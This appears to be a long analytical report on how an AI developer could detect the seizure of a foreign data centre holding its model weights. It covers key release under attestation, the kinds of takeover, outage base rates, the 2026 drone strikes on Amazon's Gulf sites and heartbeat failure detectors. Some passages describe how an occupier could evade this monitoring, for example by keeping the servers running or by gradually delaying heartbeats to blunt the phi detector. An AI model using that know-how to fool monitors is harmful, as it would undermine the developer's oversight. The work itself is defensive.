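# Telling the takeover of a foreign AI facility from an ordinary outage, from a distance

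## What the developer controls from abroad, and what counts as a takeover

Companies that build large AI models run some of them in data centres abroad. To run a model, a computer must read its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run the model without the company's consent. A company can therefore encrypt the weights it sends abroad and keep the decryption key at home. It releases the key to a foreign machine only after checking that machine, and it can refuse later requests for the key if it no longer trusts the site.

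The refusal is useful only if the company knows when to use it. A data centre that stops responding may have lost power or been occupied by an army. One that responds normally may already be under someone else's control. From another country, these cases can look alike. No government or armed group is publicly known to have seized a facility holding the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day). The nearest evidence comes from nuclear sites, telecom networks and ordinary cloud data centres, and it only partly applies to AI facilities.

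### The parties

The developer is the company that owns the model and controls the keys to its weights. The operator, often a local firm, runs the building and the machines from day to day. The host state is the government of the country where the facility stands. *Trust & Threat Model*, by the chip maker NVIDIA, is a guide to running a model on hardware that the model's owner does not trust. In its model, the operator manages the physical servers, their firmware updates, the network, the storage and the response to incidents. The developer relies on the operator for availability but does not trust it with unencrypted weights, keys or the memory of a running model.

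The operator and the host state are formally separate, but less so in practice. At Stargate UAE, a large computing cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi, the Emirati AI company G42 reportedly owns and funds the site, while OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms are to run the models and software inside it (Chavez 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42 (Reuters, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The host state would not need to replace such an operator to direct it.

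### How the weights reach a foreign machine

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a public reference design by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the procedure in detail. Before sending anything abroad, the developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key. The second key stays in a key management service, a server that uses keys on request and is designed never to release them. The facility stores the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key. Both are unreadable without the key in the service, so they can be kept on ordinary disks in the foreign building.

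Next the operator starts a machine, and a program under the operator's control opens a trusted execution environment. This is a hardware-protected part of the processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read its memory, even through the operating system. The program that runs inside is a general-purpose loader, which contains no secrets because anyone with a copy could extract them.

The hardware computes hashes (short numerical fingerprints) of the code in the environment and puts them in a signed report called the attestation evidence. The report identifies the hardware, firmware and software that are running. It also includes a public key, P, used only for this exchange.

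The loader then requests the key by sending the evidence and E(K, D) to the key service over an encrypted channel. The messages pass through proxy programs on the operator's own machine, but the encryption prevents the operator from reading them. The key service verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those the developer has approved. If they match, it recovers D, encrypts it again under P and sends back E(P, D), which only the loader holding the private half of P can open.

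The loader now decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer requests. From this point, the foreign building contains readable weights, because methods for computing on encrypted data are still far too slow for large models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. Most of the computing happens on separate accelerator chips, some of which, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected environment. If the chip has no such environment, or the developer does not use it, the weights travel to the chip unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is not fully secure.

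### Which powers remain afterwards

The developer can deny a key to the next machine that requests one, or remove a software version from the approved list so that machines running it no longer qualify for keys. It can also log every use of the key service and look for unexpected requests. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline by default and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt. A developer that routes its customers' requests itself can also stop sending them to the site.

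Revocation means refusing a facility further keys or invalidating keys it already has. The reference design directly provides only for refusal. A machine that has received the key D can keep using it until the machine loses power or its program discards the key. The developer can write the program to discard D at set times and request it again, and the operator cannot remove that feature without changing the hashes.

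The developer's power also depends on where the key service runs. The most convenient place is the cloud provider that hosts the model, but an intruder who captured the developer's administrator account there could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. Running the service on the developer's own machines elsewhere removes that risk, but its traffic then has to cross an outside network, and a severed cable would stop new keys just as a deliberate refusal would. The key service can also run inside the protected environment at the facility, so that the key never leaves the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the two highest security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for model weights as in effect requiring this. It protects well against theft over the network, but it puts the key service inside the facility the developer fears losing, so the developer would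 have to add another control to keep a veto at home.

Keys do not give the developer control of the building, however they are arranged. NVIDIA acknowledges that the operator can still switch off a server, block its network connection or refuse to start the protected machine. NVIDIA also says its design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through traces such as timing or power use. Anyone who possesses a running server has time to try both.

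Contracts provide additional, slower remedies. Microsoft runs its Azure cloud inside G42's data centres in the UAE under an agreement that provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE as of October 2025.

### Four kinds of takeover

A takeover is any event after which someone other than the agreed operator decides what happens to the machines, whether or not service stops. An ordinary outage is a loss of service or contact, including from accidents or war damage, with no change in who controls the facility. The definition of a takeover depends on who controls the machines because whoever decides whether a server stays on and who may open it also decides how long and how hard an attacker can work on the chip's protection.

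Armed seizure is the plainest case. Soldiers, police or a militia enter the site, and the staff leave or work under guard. What the occupiers gain depends on whether the servers are still running. The decrypted weights are held in working memory and the disks hold only encrypted files, so a server that loses power loses the decrypted weights and needs the key again after a restart. Occupiers who understand this will keep the servers running, and the site will still look healthy from abroad.

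A government can also expropriate the facility by decree and appoint new managers. The technicians may keep their jobs, and the machines may keep running without a restart. The attestation evidence need not change, since it describes the hardware and software, not who employs the staff. But expropriation is usually public, so the developer may learn of it from the news before any instrument detects a change.

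A legal order can change who controls a facility while leaving the operator, its managers and its staff in place. Host governments may have lawful powers to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), and even close allies have legal and intelligence frameworks that do not always fit American interests. Many such orders are not takeovers. A demand for one customer's records, for example, leaves the operator in charge of the machines. But if a court forbids the operator to shut the servers down, or a ministry makes it admit the ministry's engineers, the operator is carrying out someone else's decisions and control has changed.

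Covert access under official pressure is the hardest kind of takeover to detect. An intelligence service persuades or coerces the operator, or a few of its employees, to attach equipment to a server or install altered firmware, while the facility goes on serving customers. Brookings includes covert access, for surveillance or for manipulation of AI systems, among the ways a foreign facility could be compromised. This is close to ordinary theft, but a service that can have a server opened whenever it likes controls that server, which a burglar who copies a disk and leaves does not.

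Pressure from a host government does not by itself count as a takeover, because the agreed operator is still running the machines. Brookings expects host states to gain leverage over American decisions as facilities become expensive to move. In a trade dispute, a government might use that leverage by threatening a facility without interfering with it. Such a threat would give the developer good reason to watch the facility more closely.

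### Ordinary causes of silence

The same symptoms have many innocent causes. When a transformer or generator fails, whole halls of servers go down together. When cooling fails, machines slow down or shut off to avoid damage. A cut fibre cable leaves the servers running normally but unreachable from outside. A faulty update to the monitoring system can also stop reports from a site that is otherwise working properly.

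War damage and national internet shutdowns are harder to classify because they involve armed forces or the host state. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, the authorities had to cut the power as an emergency measure, but there was no sign that anyone had taken the sites from Amazon. A government that orders its telecom companies to close the country's international links acts deliberately, but its reasons may be unrelated to AI, and the operator remains in charge of the facility.

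These events can also overlap with a takeover. A government planning a seizure could close the national network first, and troops sent to guard a bombed data centre could stay and start giving orders. Even a true innocent explanation for the silence therefore doesn't rule out a takeover during it.

### Contact and control

The developer has contact with the facility if it still receives telemetry (status data from machines and building systems) and heartbeats (small signed messages sent at fixed intervals to show that a machine is running and reachable). It has control if it can decide what happens to the machines. It can have either without the other, as the hypothetical examples in the table show.

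| | Control unchanged | Control changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Contact present** | The agreed operator runs the site, and heartbeats arrive on time. | A ministry orders the operator to admit its engineers. Customers notice nothing, and heartbeats arrive on time. |
| **Contact lost** | An excavator cuts the fibre cable. The operator's staff keep the servers running and wait for the repair. | Soldiers occupy the building and disconnect its outside lines. |

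The developer can see whether it has contact with the facility, but it has to infer who controls the facility. If it revokes at every loss of contact, each cut cable causes a false alarm, meaning a revocation when no takeover has happened. If it acts only when it loses contact, it may never notice a takeover by the ministry's engineers if they maintain contact. Late detection, the time between a takeover and the developer's response, then has no upper limit.

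If the developer runs the key service at home, losing contact also stops a machine from fetching new keys, whoever controls it, without anyone having to decide to cut it off. Machines that are already running keep their weights. While contact lasts, the service issues keys by default, so people who take over the facility and keep it in contact can restart a server with approved hardware and software, pass the check and receive a key from the developer.

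Contact is often partial. A site may stop sending data from its cooling plant while its servers keep requesting keys. The developer then has to judge which channel has failed and whether somebody disabled it deliberately.

### The state of hosting in the Gulf

Plans for very large sites in the UAE have made the problem practical. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with G42 leading a consortium of American partners. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster, and the rest is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The first phase is expected to have around 100,000 NVIDIA GB300 processors, according to Chavez.

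The war with Iran has since changed the plan. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing six unnamed people, that the UAE was revising the project. Four of them said it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, and officials were considering air defences and underground halls. The first phase was to continue with some added protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. If the dispersal goes ahead, a developer will have more sites to watch and more links that can fail, but it will also be able to compare a site that stops responding with those nearby.

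Whether OpenAI will move in is less certain. It had agreed to be the first tenant and planned eventually to take a fifth of the campus's capacity. In September, people familiar with the matter said it had still not signed a lease, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. No report of a signature had surfaced by late November. Around the start of that month, OpenAI signed other agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public-sector uses, Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. These show that the relationship is active, but not whether OpenAI will sign the lease.

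Accounts of the building work also differ somewhat. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished, but later that month The National said the first phase's progress was unclear. According to the same column, the UAE has access to advanced American chips without individual licences until about April 2027. At least until then, an open seizure by the state would put that access at risk.

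Some of OpenAI's models already run in the UAE, regardless of what happens to the lease. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* describes an option for eligible organisations to have their requests processed only on graphics processors (GPUs) in the UAE. In August 2026 the option covered only GPT-5.2 and excluded the newer GPT-5.6 family, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. At the end of October OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 and one member of the newer family, GPT-5.6 Luna, and by late November it listed the family as a whole. OpenAI does not say that the weights of these models are in the UAE, but a processor cannot run a model without reading its weights, so they must be there at least while they are in use.

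The buildings that hold them are harder to identify. OpenAI's description of the option names no facility or operator. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* reports that OpenAI's separate service for storing customers' data in the country uses Microsoft's Azure data centres. However, the models may run in a different building from the one that stores the conversations. An answer on Microsoft's support forum says that reserved Azure capacity in the UAE keeps model processing local, which is suggestive but weak evidence.

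Even the presence of Anthropic's models in the region is unproven. Amazon offers several Claude models to customers in the UAE and Bahrain through global routing (Basudan, *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic’s Claude models*). This system can send a request to any supported commercial region in the world for processing, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), so a customer in Dubai may be using weights held only on another continent.

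The least is known about how developers protect their chips and model weights. Chavez reports that Microsoft has considered a physical and logical barrier around advanced chips and model weights at its UAE sites, which it calls a "vault within a vault". OpenAI does not describe how it guards the weights used for its UAE service. Remote key release is a published design, but its use at any Gulf facility is unconfirmed. There appears to be no public information about who holds the decryption keys for the models now running in the UAE, or in which country.

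## How often foreign facilities fail for ordinary reasons

A developer cannot tell whether a silence is unusual until it knows how often the site normally goes silent. A two-hour gap in a facility's heartbeats means very little if it happens most months, whenever a contractor works on the routers, but it warrants at least a telephone call if it has not happened in three years. The developer therefore needs a record of when each past failure at each site began, how long it lasted, which channels went quiet, what the operator said at the time and what cause the engineers eventually found. The operator's first explanation and the final cause need separate columns because they can differ, as they did for a day and a half in Amazon's case in the Gulf.

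The developer wants to know how often it will lose contact with one particular building, but a new site has no outage record. It has to use figures from elsewhere, and none of them fits well because each measures something different. Survey researchers count outages that hurt a business, cable companies count breaks, and campaigners count government orders.

### Power, cooling and software faults

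The Uptime Institute, which researches and certifies data centres, has surveyed operators for 16 years. In its 2025 survey, half of the operators reported an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020 (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026, *Annual outage analysis 2026*). One in ten of those outages was serious or severe. The share of operators reporting an outage has since fallen below half (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*).

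If outages occur at a constant average rate, a 50% chance of at least one in three years implies about 0.23 outages a year (ln 2 ÷ 3), or roughly one every four years. The survey covered whole organisations, many of which run several buildings, so the rate for a single building should be lower.

Power failures are the leading cause of outages. Most involve the batteries, generators and transfer switches that are meant to keep a facility running when the public grid fails. Cooling failures are less common, but AI servers produce more heat per rack and strain both the power and cooling systems. Outages that start with fibre and connectivity problems are increasing, and Donnellan and colleagues found that they are more likely to be long. Human error contributed to nine outages in ten. A developer that has the operator's maintenance calendar can therefore explain some losses of contact without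 investigating them.

It is unclear how far this applies to large AI sites, where failures are "not yet well understood", according to the same analysis. Builders put up some sites quickly, using designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining with little backup equipment, though newer sites tend to be sturdier. A worldwide shortage of generators and switchgear has also pushed some owners towards second-hand or unproven parts.

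Uptime rates the accuracy of public outage reports as poor and the accuracy of the confidential incident reports its members share as good or very good. A developer would do better to require access to the operator's internal incident records in the contract than to count public reports.

Most faults are too small to appear in either count. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, a page that tracks Amazon's status notices, listed nine incidents in the 90 days to mid-November 2026, with an average repair time of 1.8 hours. Spread over the 25 or so regions on the page, that is about one and a half public incidents per region each year. The average understates repair times because it excludes incidents that haven't ended. At that point, the outages in the UAE and Bahrain had been open for more than eight months.

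One of the small faults cut off information without stopping the machines. On 11 November, Amazon's Tokyo region had trouble launching new servers. Existing servers kept running, but for about three hours their health data arrived late or not at all, and customers' alarms switched to an "insufficient data" state. The fault began at 6:46 a.m. Pacific time, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, first posted a notice at 7:40. It didn't publicly mention the missing health data until 8:40, nearly two hours after the fault began, when it advised customers to rely on their own measurements (AWS, 2026).

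### Hardware faults in large clusters

Individual chips fail far more often than buildings. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 processors was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta's engineers traced about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

Stargate UAE's first phase is expected to have 100,000 processors, which at the same rate per chip would mean about 47 interruptions a day. This is only a rough guide, because the UAE cluster will use newer chips and because training runs are unusually fragile, since one faulty processor can halt thousands of others. At a site that answers customers' requests, the same fault stops only one server or a small group of them.

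Such faults should not make a whole site go silent, so they do not belong in the count of silent episodes. But the restarts that follow them may cause a large, healthy site to send the key service dozens of unplanned requests a day. A developer that treated each request as suspicious would soon stop looking at them.

### Cable cuts and government shutdowns

The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, estimates that 150 to 200 submarine cable faults occur worldwide each year. Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of them. Repairs usually take days or weeks, and longer if the repair ship has to wait for permits or safe passage.

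A cut cable rarely isolates a country that has several. On 6 September 2025, cables broke in the Red Sea near Jeddah, among them SMW4 and IMEWE, two systems that link Europe with the Gulf and South Asia. Users in the UAE, India and Pakistan noticed slower connections. Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud to expect delays on traffic through the Middle East, and rerouted the data. A developer with a site in Abu Dhabi would probably still have received the site's heartbeats, but late. A site is more likely to be cut off if its supposedly separate lines share a cable, a landing station or a trench.

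Governments cut off internet access more often than ships' anchors do. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. An average per country would mislead, because Myanmar and India accounted for more than half and many shutdowns covered only a province or a city. A developer should instead look up the host state's history of shutdowns, including the hours at which it tends to act. Iraq, for example, has for years switched off the internet for a few hours on the mornings of school examinations, so a developer could note those dates in advance. The Taliban gave no such notice when they closed almost all of Afghanistan's connections for about 48 hours from 29 September 2025.

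### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The most closely timed outage at a Gulf data centre involved ordinary cloud computing. Amazon's UAE region has three zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power supply. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit the first of these zones. The table follows the AWS log and uses Pacific time, which is twelve hours behind the UAE. The times of the posts are the log's timestamps, while the time of the strike is Amazon's later estimate.

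| Pacific time | Time since the strike | Event or post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, about 4:30 a.m. | 0 | Drones strike a data centre in one UAE zone. |
| 4:51 a.m. | 21 minutes | Amazon is investigating "issues" in the region. |
| 5:19 a.m. | 49 minutes | It blames a "localized power issue" in one zone. |
| 9:41 a.m. | 5 hours 11 minutes | It reports that "objects" struck the building and started a fire. |
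| 10:46 p.m. | 18 hours 16 minutes | A second UAE zone has a "localized power issue". |
| 11:09 p.m. | 18 hours 39 minutes | A zone in Bahrain has one too. |
| 2 March, 6:22 a.m. | about 26 hours | Recovery will take at least a day and requires coordination with local authorities. |
| 4:19 p.m. | nearly 36 hours | Amazon attributes the damage in both countries to drones. |

Some accounts give the date as 3 March because it was already 3 March in the UAE when Amazon said drones had hit its buildings. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) described this as the first time the company had said so. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026) also gives 5:19 and 9:41 as the times of the posts.

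Amazon's account contains one contradiction. At 9:41 Amazon posted that the strike happened at around 4:30, but early the next morning it wrote that the zone had lost power at approximately 4:00. The fire department cut the power because of the fire, so the power cannot have gone off before the strike, and at least one of the times is wrong. A developer comparing its last heartbeat with Amazon's account would have faced a half-hour uncertainty about when the power went off.

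The fire department shut off both the main supply and the generators. More than five hours after the strike, Amazon was still "awaiting permission" to turn the power back on. It did not say whose permission it needed, and the later reference to "local authorities" is no more specific. The fire service or another safety authority is most likely.

For those hours, someone other than the operator decided whether the machines had electricity. This was an emergency measure, not a takeover, but the start of a seizure could have looked much the same to a developer abroad: a whole building going dark at once, outsiders controlling the power, and the operator waiting for an authority it did not name.

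Amazon was accurate when it reported a "localized power issue", but it gave customers almost no information. It may not have known about the strike when it first used the phrase, but it used the same words for the second UAE zone thirteen hours after publicly reporting objects, sparks and fire at the first. The wording looks more like a stock description of the symptom than a diagnosis. A public log therefore shows only the latest time at which a company could have learned the cause. Amazon knew by 9:41 that something had hit the building, and its staff on site may have known within minutes of the strike.

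The log also does not show what a developer could have learned privately. A tenant in direct contact with the control room might have heard about the fire immediately. Customers further down the chain heard less. Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026), a notice from a software company that runs services on Amazon's cloud, reported degraded systems an hour and a half after the strike and a "power outage" 24 minutes later. Red Hat was still posting updates on 4 March, but never mentioned drones or a fire.

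Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the incident was connected with that day's missile and drone attacks when asked, according to a Reuters report cited by webhosting.today. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported the outage alongside the attacks while Amazon was still writing only of "objects". A developer that read the news as well as the status page could have guessed the cause a day before Amazon confirmed it. It would have needed to treat the details with caution, because the headline mentions missiles and Dubai, while Amazon later named drones and the Wall Street Journal placed the damaged facility in Abu Dhabi.

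Automated labels did not help. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), which republishes Amazon's notices, classifies the outage as "minor" above a summary that describes drone strikes and more than 39 days of disruption.

The first repair forecasts were just as unreliable. At 6:09 a.m. on the first day, Amazon expected recovery to be "multiple hours away". By the next morning, it expected recovery to take at least a day. A second Bahraini zone failed in April. On 30 April, Amazon announced that Bahrain was unavailable, that the UAE could not reliably support customers, and that restoring normal operations would take several months.

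By mid-September, more than 130 services in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and five had been restored in each place, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. On 15 September Amazon gave up on the data held only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported the loss as permanent. Earlier that month, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status notice from the database company MongoDB, warned that its customers' systems in Bahrain could not be changed or moved elsewhere.

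During a war, a long silence is therefore weak evidence of a takeover. A rule that treated any silence of more than a week as a takeover would have been wrong about Amazon's buildings.

### How often states seize foreign-owned assets

The frequency of government takeovers is much harder to measure, and the richest data are old. In *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980), the political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted about 1,500 foreign-owned firms that governments in 76 developing countries had forced their owners to give up between 1960 and 1976. This happened in roughly 500 separate acts, an average of three firms at a time. A state that takes one foreign company often takes others too, so the risks to a developer's three sites in one country are not independent.

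Seizures have become less common since then, but they still happen, and wealthy democracies can carry them out too. In July 2023 Russia put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under temporary state management. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and suspended the order in November. Nexperia kept the same owner and, for the most part, the same staff. A similar order at a data centre could produce a takeover without the facility ever going offline.

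These cases are a poor guide to AI facilities. An oil well keeps producing after its foreign owner leaves, whereas a seized AI site depends on foreign chips, spare parts and software, and on keys that the developer can withhold. That should make an open seizure less attractive. But someone who wants only a copy of the weights needs control only briefly and has no reason to announce it. Such a takeover would not appear in lists of expropriations, which count public decrees.

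No seizure of a facility with frontier weights is publicly known, but this does not establish how likely one is. For example, 25 foreign sites operating for four years each would give 100 site-years. If the risk of takeover were 3% per site per year, the chance of seeing none would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. At 0.5% per year, it would be about 61%. A record of zero would therefore be compatible with any rate from almost nothing to about 3%, assuming that somebody would have noticed a takeover.

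### An illustrative year at one site

The developer still needs a starting estimate. The table below gives assumed figures for a hypothetical year at one site. It counts every innocent event that cuts off telemetry or heartbeats from most of the building for long enough to alarm someone. The figures are higher than Uptime's survey would suggest because they include short losses of contact that no customer would notice.

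| Innocent cause | Silent episodes a year |
|---|---|
| Faults in monitoring software | 8 |
| Network faults inside the host country | 5 |
| Mistakes during planned maintenance | 3 |
| Power or cooling failures | 2 |
| Submarine cable faults | 1 |
| Government shutdowns, emergencies or war damage | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** |

Suppose the site has a 0.5% chance of a takeover each year, and every takeover begins with a silence. In an average year the developer would see 20 innocent silences and 0.005 hostile ones, so the odds that any given silence marks a takeover are 0.005 to 20, or 1 to 4,000. These are the prior odds, meaning the odds when the developer knows only that contact has stopped. Further evidence can raise or lower them.

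The odds of a takeover change in proportion to the assumptions. If only half of takeovers begin with a silence, the odds fall to 1 to 8,000, and the calculation leaves out the other half. If instead the takeover risk is 2% a year, the odds rise to 1 to 1,000. The developer can also count only longer silences. If two innocent silences a year last longer than six hours, and takeovers always do, the odds for a silence of that length are 1 to 400. However, the developer has to wait six hours to learn whether a silence is that long.

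War affects both the risk of a takeover and the number of silences with ordinary causes. If it raised the yearly risk of a takeover tenfold, to 5%, and ordinary silences fivefold, to 100 a year, the odds that a given silence meant a takeover would be 1 to 2,000, only twice the peacetime odds.

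## What lost telemetry shows and what it cannot show

The developer has to establish that contact has really stopped before it can judge how likely it is that the silence means a takeover. Messages between continents arrive late or go missing every day, so a minute without data may mean nothing. Software engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because a program that runs on many computers needs a way to detect when one of them fails. Their methods detect a loss of contact well but do not identify its cause. Contact can also continue after a takeover. Inspectors in Vienna received monitoring data from Ukraine's largest nuclear plant for most of the first four months of its occupation.

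### Heartbeats and timeouts

In the simplest arrangement, each server at the foreign site sends the developer a heartbeat every 60 seconds. A monitoring program at home restarts a timer whenever one arrives. If the timer reaches a fixed limit, called the timeout, the program marks the server as suspect. It removes the mark if a heartbeat arrives later.

The server should sign each heartbeat with a key held in its hardware and include a number that the developer has just sent it. Otherwise someone could record a day's heartbeats, switch the server off and replay them. A valid heartbeat shows that a machine holding that key was running and reachable a moment ago, but not who has physical access to it.

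A shorter timeout detects dead servers sooner but causes more false alarms. With a limit of 75 seconds, the developer learns of a dead server in little more than a minute, but also gets an alarm whenever a heartbeat is 15 seconds late. A limit of ten minutes prevents nearly all of those false alarms but delays the real ones by about nine minutes. The right limit depends on what the developer does after an alarm, because it can tolerate many false alarms if the next step is a second check, but very few if the next step is revocation.

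### Dead, slow or cut off

Suppose the heartbeats from one server stop at noon. The server may have lost power, it may be too overloaded to send anything, or it may be running normally behind a severed cable. The developer receives nothing in all three cases, so a rule based only on heartbeats cannot distinguish them. A longer timeout can rule out an overloaded server if the developer knows the longest delay an overload can cause, but it cannot rule out a severed cable, because no heartbeats will arrive until somebody repairs it.

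Two well-known results in computer science address related but more specific problems. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied the consensus problem, in which several running programs, or processes, each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on the same value. They proved that no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process may stop without warning. Their proof starts from a position where both outcomes are possible. It then shows that, from any such undecided position, the system can take further steps, with every message eventually delivered, and remain undecided. Repeating this forever produces a run in which no process ever decides.

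Fischer and colleagues assume that every message arrives eventually, though possibly after a very long delay, and that processes have no synchronised clocks, which rules out timeouts. They also assume that a process cannot tell a dead neighbour from a slow one. Their theorem is about whether processes can reach agreement under these assumptions, and they point out that it does not make such problems unsolvable in practice. The theorem does not directly apply to a developer watching one building, who is not trying to reach consensus with it. It would matter more if the developer ran several key servers that had to agree on a revocation.

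Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* examines how much help the processes would need to reach agreement. It gives each process a failure detector, a component that keeps a list of processes it suspects have crashed. The list can be wrong. A detector is complete if it eventually suspects every process that crashes. Accuracy limits its wrong suspicions. The weakest accuracy the paper considers requires only that, after some point, the other processes no longer suspect at least one working process. The paper shows that a complete detector with only this accuracy is enough for consensus as long as a majority of the processes keep working.

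Chandra and Toueg also described a way to build such a detector. Every process regularly sends an "is-alive" message to the others. If a neighbour's message doesn't arrive in time, the process adds that neighbour to its list of suspects. If the message arrives later, the process removes the neighbour from the list and allows it more time in future. When delays have no upper limit, the detector can keep making mistakes forever, but Chandra and Toueg expect it to work in many practical systems. Their model assumes a reliable channel between every pair of processes, so it doesn't cover a severed cable to Abu Dhabi, which is one of the main cases for the developer.

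Chandra and Toueg mention an earlier system, Isis, that shut down any process it suspected of having crashed, which made its suspicions correct. A program that discards its key at set times similarly stops a server whose cable has been cut. The developer can then limit the damage without knowing why contact was lost, but every long cable fault will also interrupt service. Discarding the key does not protect weights that someone has already copied from the server.

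### Putting a number on a silence

A fixed timeout gives only a yes or a no. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced it with a number, φ (phi), that grows as the silence continues:

φ = −log₁₀ P(a heartbeat arrives later than the present silence)

To estimate the probability P, the monitoring program keeps the arrival times of recent heartbeats (1,000 in most of the published tests). It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats and treats the intervals as normally distributed.

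If a server's heartbeats arrive every 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, a heartbeat that hasn't arrived after 75 seconds is three standard deviations late. Under a normal distribution, the chance of an interval at least that long is about 0.00135, so φ is −log₁₀(0.00135), or about 2.9. The table shows how quickly φ rises as the silence continues.

| Silence | Chance that a normal heartbeat is still to come | φ |
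|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 50% | 0.3 |
| 65 seconds | 16% | 0.8 |
| 70 seconds | 2.3% | 1.6 |
| 75 seconds | 0.13% | 2.9 |
| 80 seconds | 0.003% | 4.5 |

A φ of 3 means that a working server on a working connection would go silent for this long about once in a thousand heartbeats, not that there is a 99.9% chance the server is dead. At one heartbeat a minute, that is 1.4 false suspicions a day for each server, or about 7,200 a day at a site with 5,000 servers. A developer should therefore pay little attention to single silent servers and watch for many going silent together.

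φ also depends on how regular the connection has been. If the standard deviation were 30 seconds instead of 5, the same 75-second silence would give a φ of only 0.5. Someone in control of the site's network could exploit this by delaying heartbeats at random until the program came to treat long gaps as normal. At one heartbeat a minute, it takes about 17 hours to replace all 1,000 stored samples. A fixed upper limit on the silence, applied alongside φ, would close this loophole.

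The normal distribution describes lost messages poorly. If the network drops a single heartbeat, the silence in the example lasts about 120 seconds and φ reaches 33. Taken literally, that value means a silence this long has a probability of one in 10³³, yet networks routinely drop single messages.

For a week in April 2004, Hayashibara and colleagues had a computer in Switzerland send a heartbeat to one in Japan about ten times a second. Neither machine failed that week, but 0.4% of the 5.8 million heartbeats went missing, in 814 bursts. In the longest burst, 1,093 heartbeats in a row were lost, and the Japanese computer received nothing for about two minutes. Raising the failure detector's alarm threshold to between 8 and 12 made it tolerate single lost heartbeats and sharply reduced false alarms, but above 10 or 11 it also became much slower to notice a real crash.

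Akka, a toolkit for programs that run on many computers, still calculates φ with the same formula in its *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*.

φ measures loss of contact and carries no information about the cause. Seventy-five seconds of silence gives the same φ whether a fuse has blown or soldiers have pulled out the cable. In the illustrative year at one site, the odds that a silence marked a takeover were 1 to 4,000, and a high φ leaves them there. It only confirms that the silence is real.

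φ is most useful for matching the response to the level of suspicion. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a computer that distributes jobs to others. At a low φ, it stops sending new jobs to the suspect machine. At a higher φ, it gives that machine's unfinished jobs to others, and it drops the machine altogether only when φ is very high. A developer could have a low φ trigger an automatic check of all its other channels to the site.

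### Separate channels

Servers send heartbeats, and sensors in the building can report the mains voltage, the state of the generators, the temperature and whether doors are open. A satellite link can carry both without using the host country's cables. The operator also publishes or sends status reports, written by people or generated by its software.

These channels narrow down the cause only if they can fail separately. Suppose two channels are each down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be out together for about 13 minutes a year, so a joint silence deserves attention. If a tenth of each channel's downtime has a shared cause, such as the failure of a common power supply, both will be out together for more than four hours a year. War makes shared causes much more likely. For example, a satellite dish doesn't depend on the national telephone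 company, but anyone with access to the roof can disable it.

The table compares three kinds of silence at a hypothetical site whose sensors and satellite link have their own batteries.

| | Power failure | Fibre cut | Staged disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Server heartbeats** | Stop across whole halls, often when backup batteries run out | Stop on the cable and continue by satellite | Stop in an order that no single fault explains |
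| **Building sensors** | Report a fall in voltage and generators starting | Report normal power and temperature by satellite | Report normal power until they stop too |
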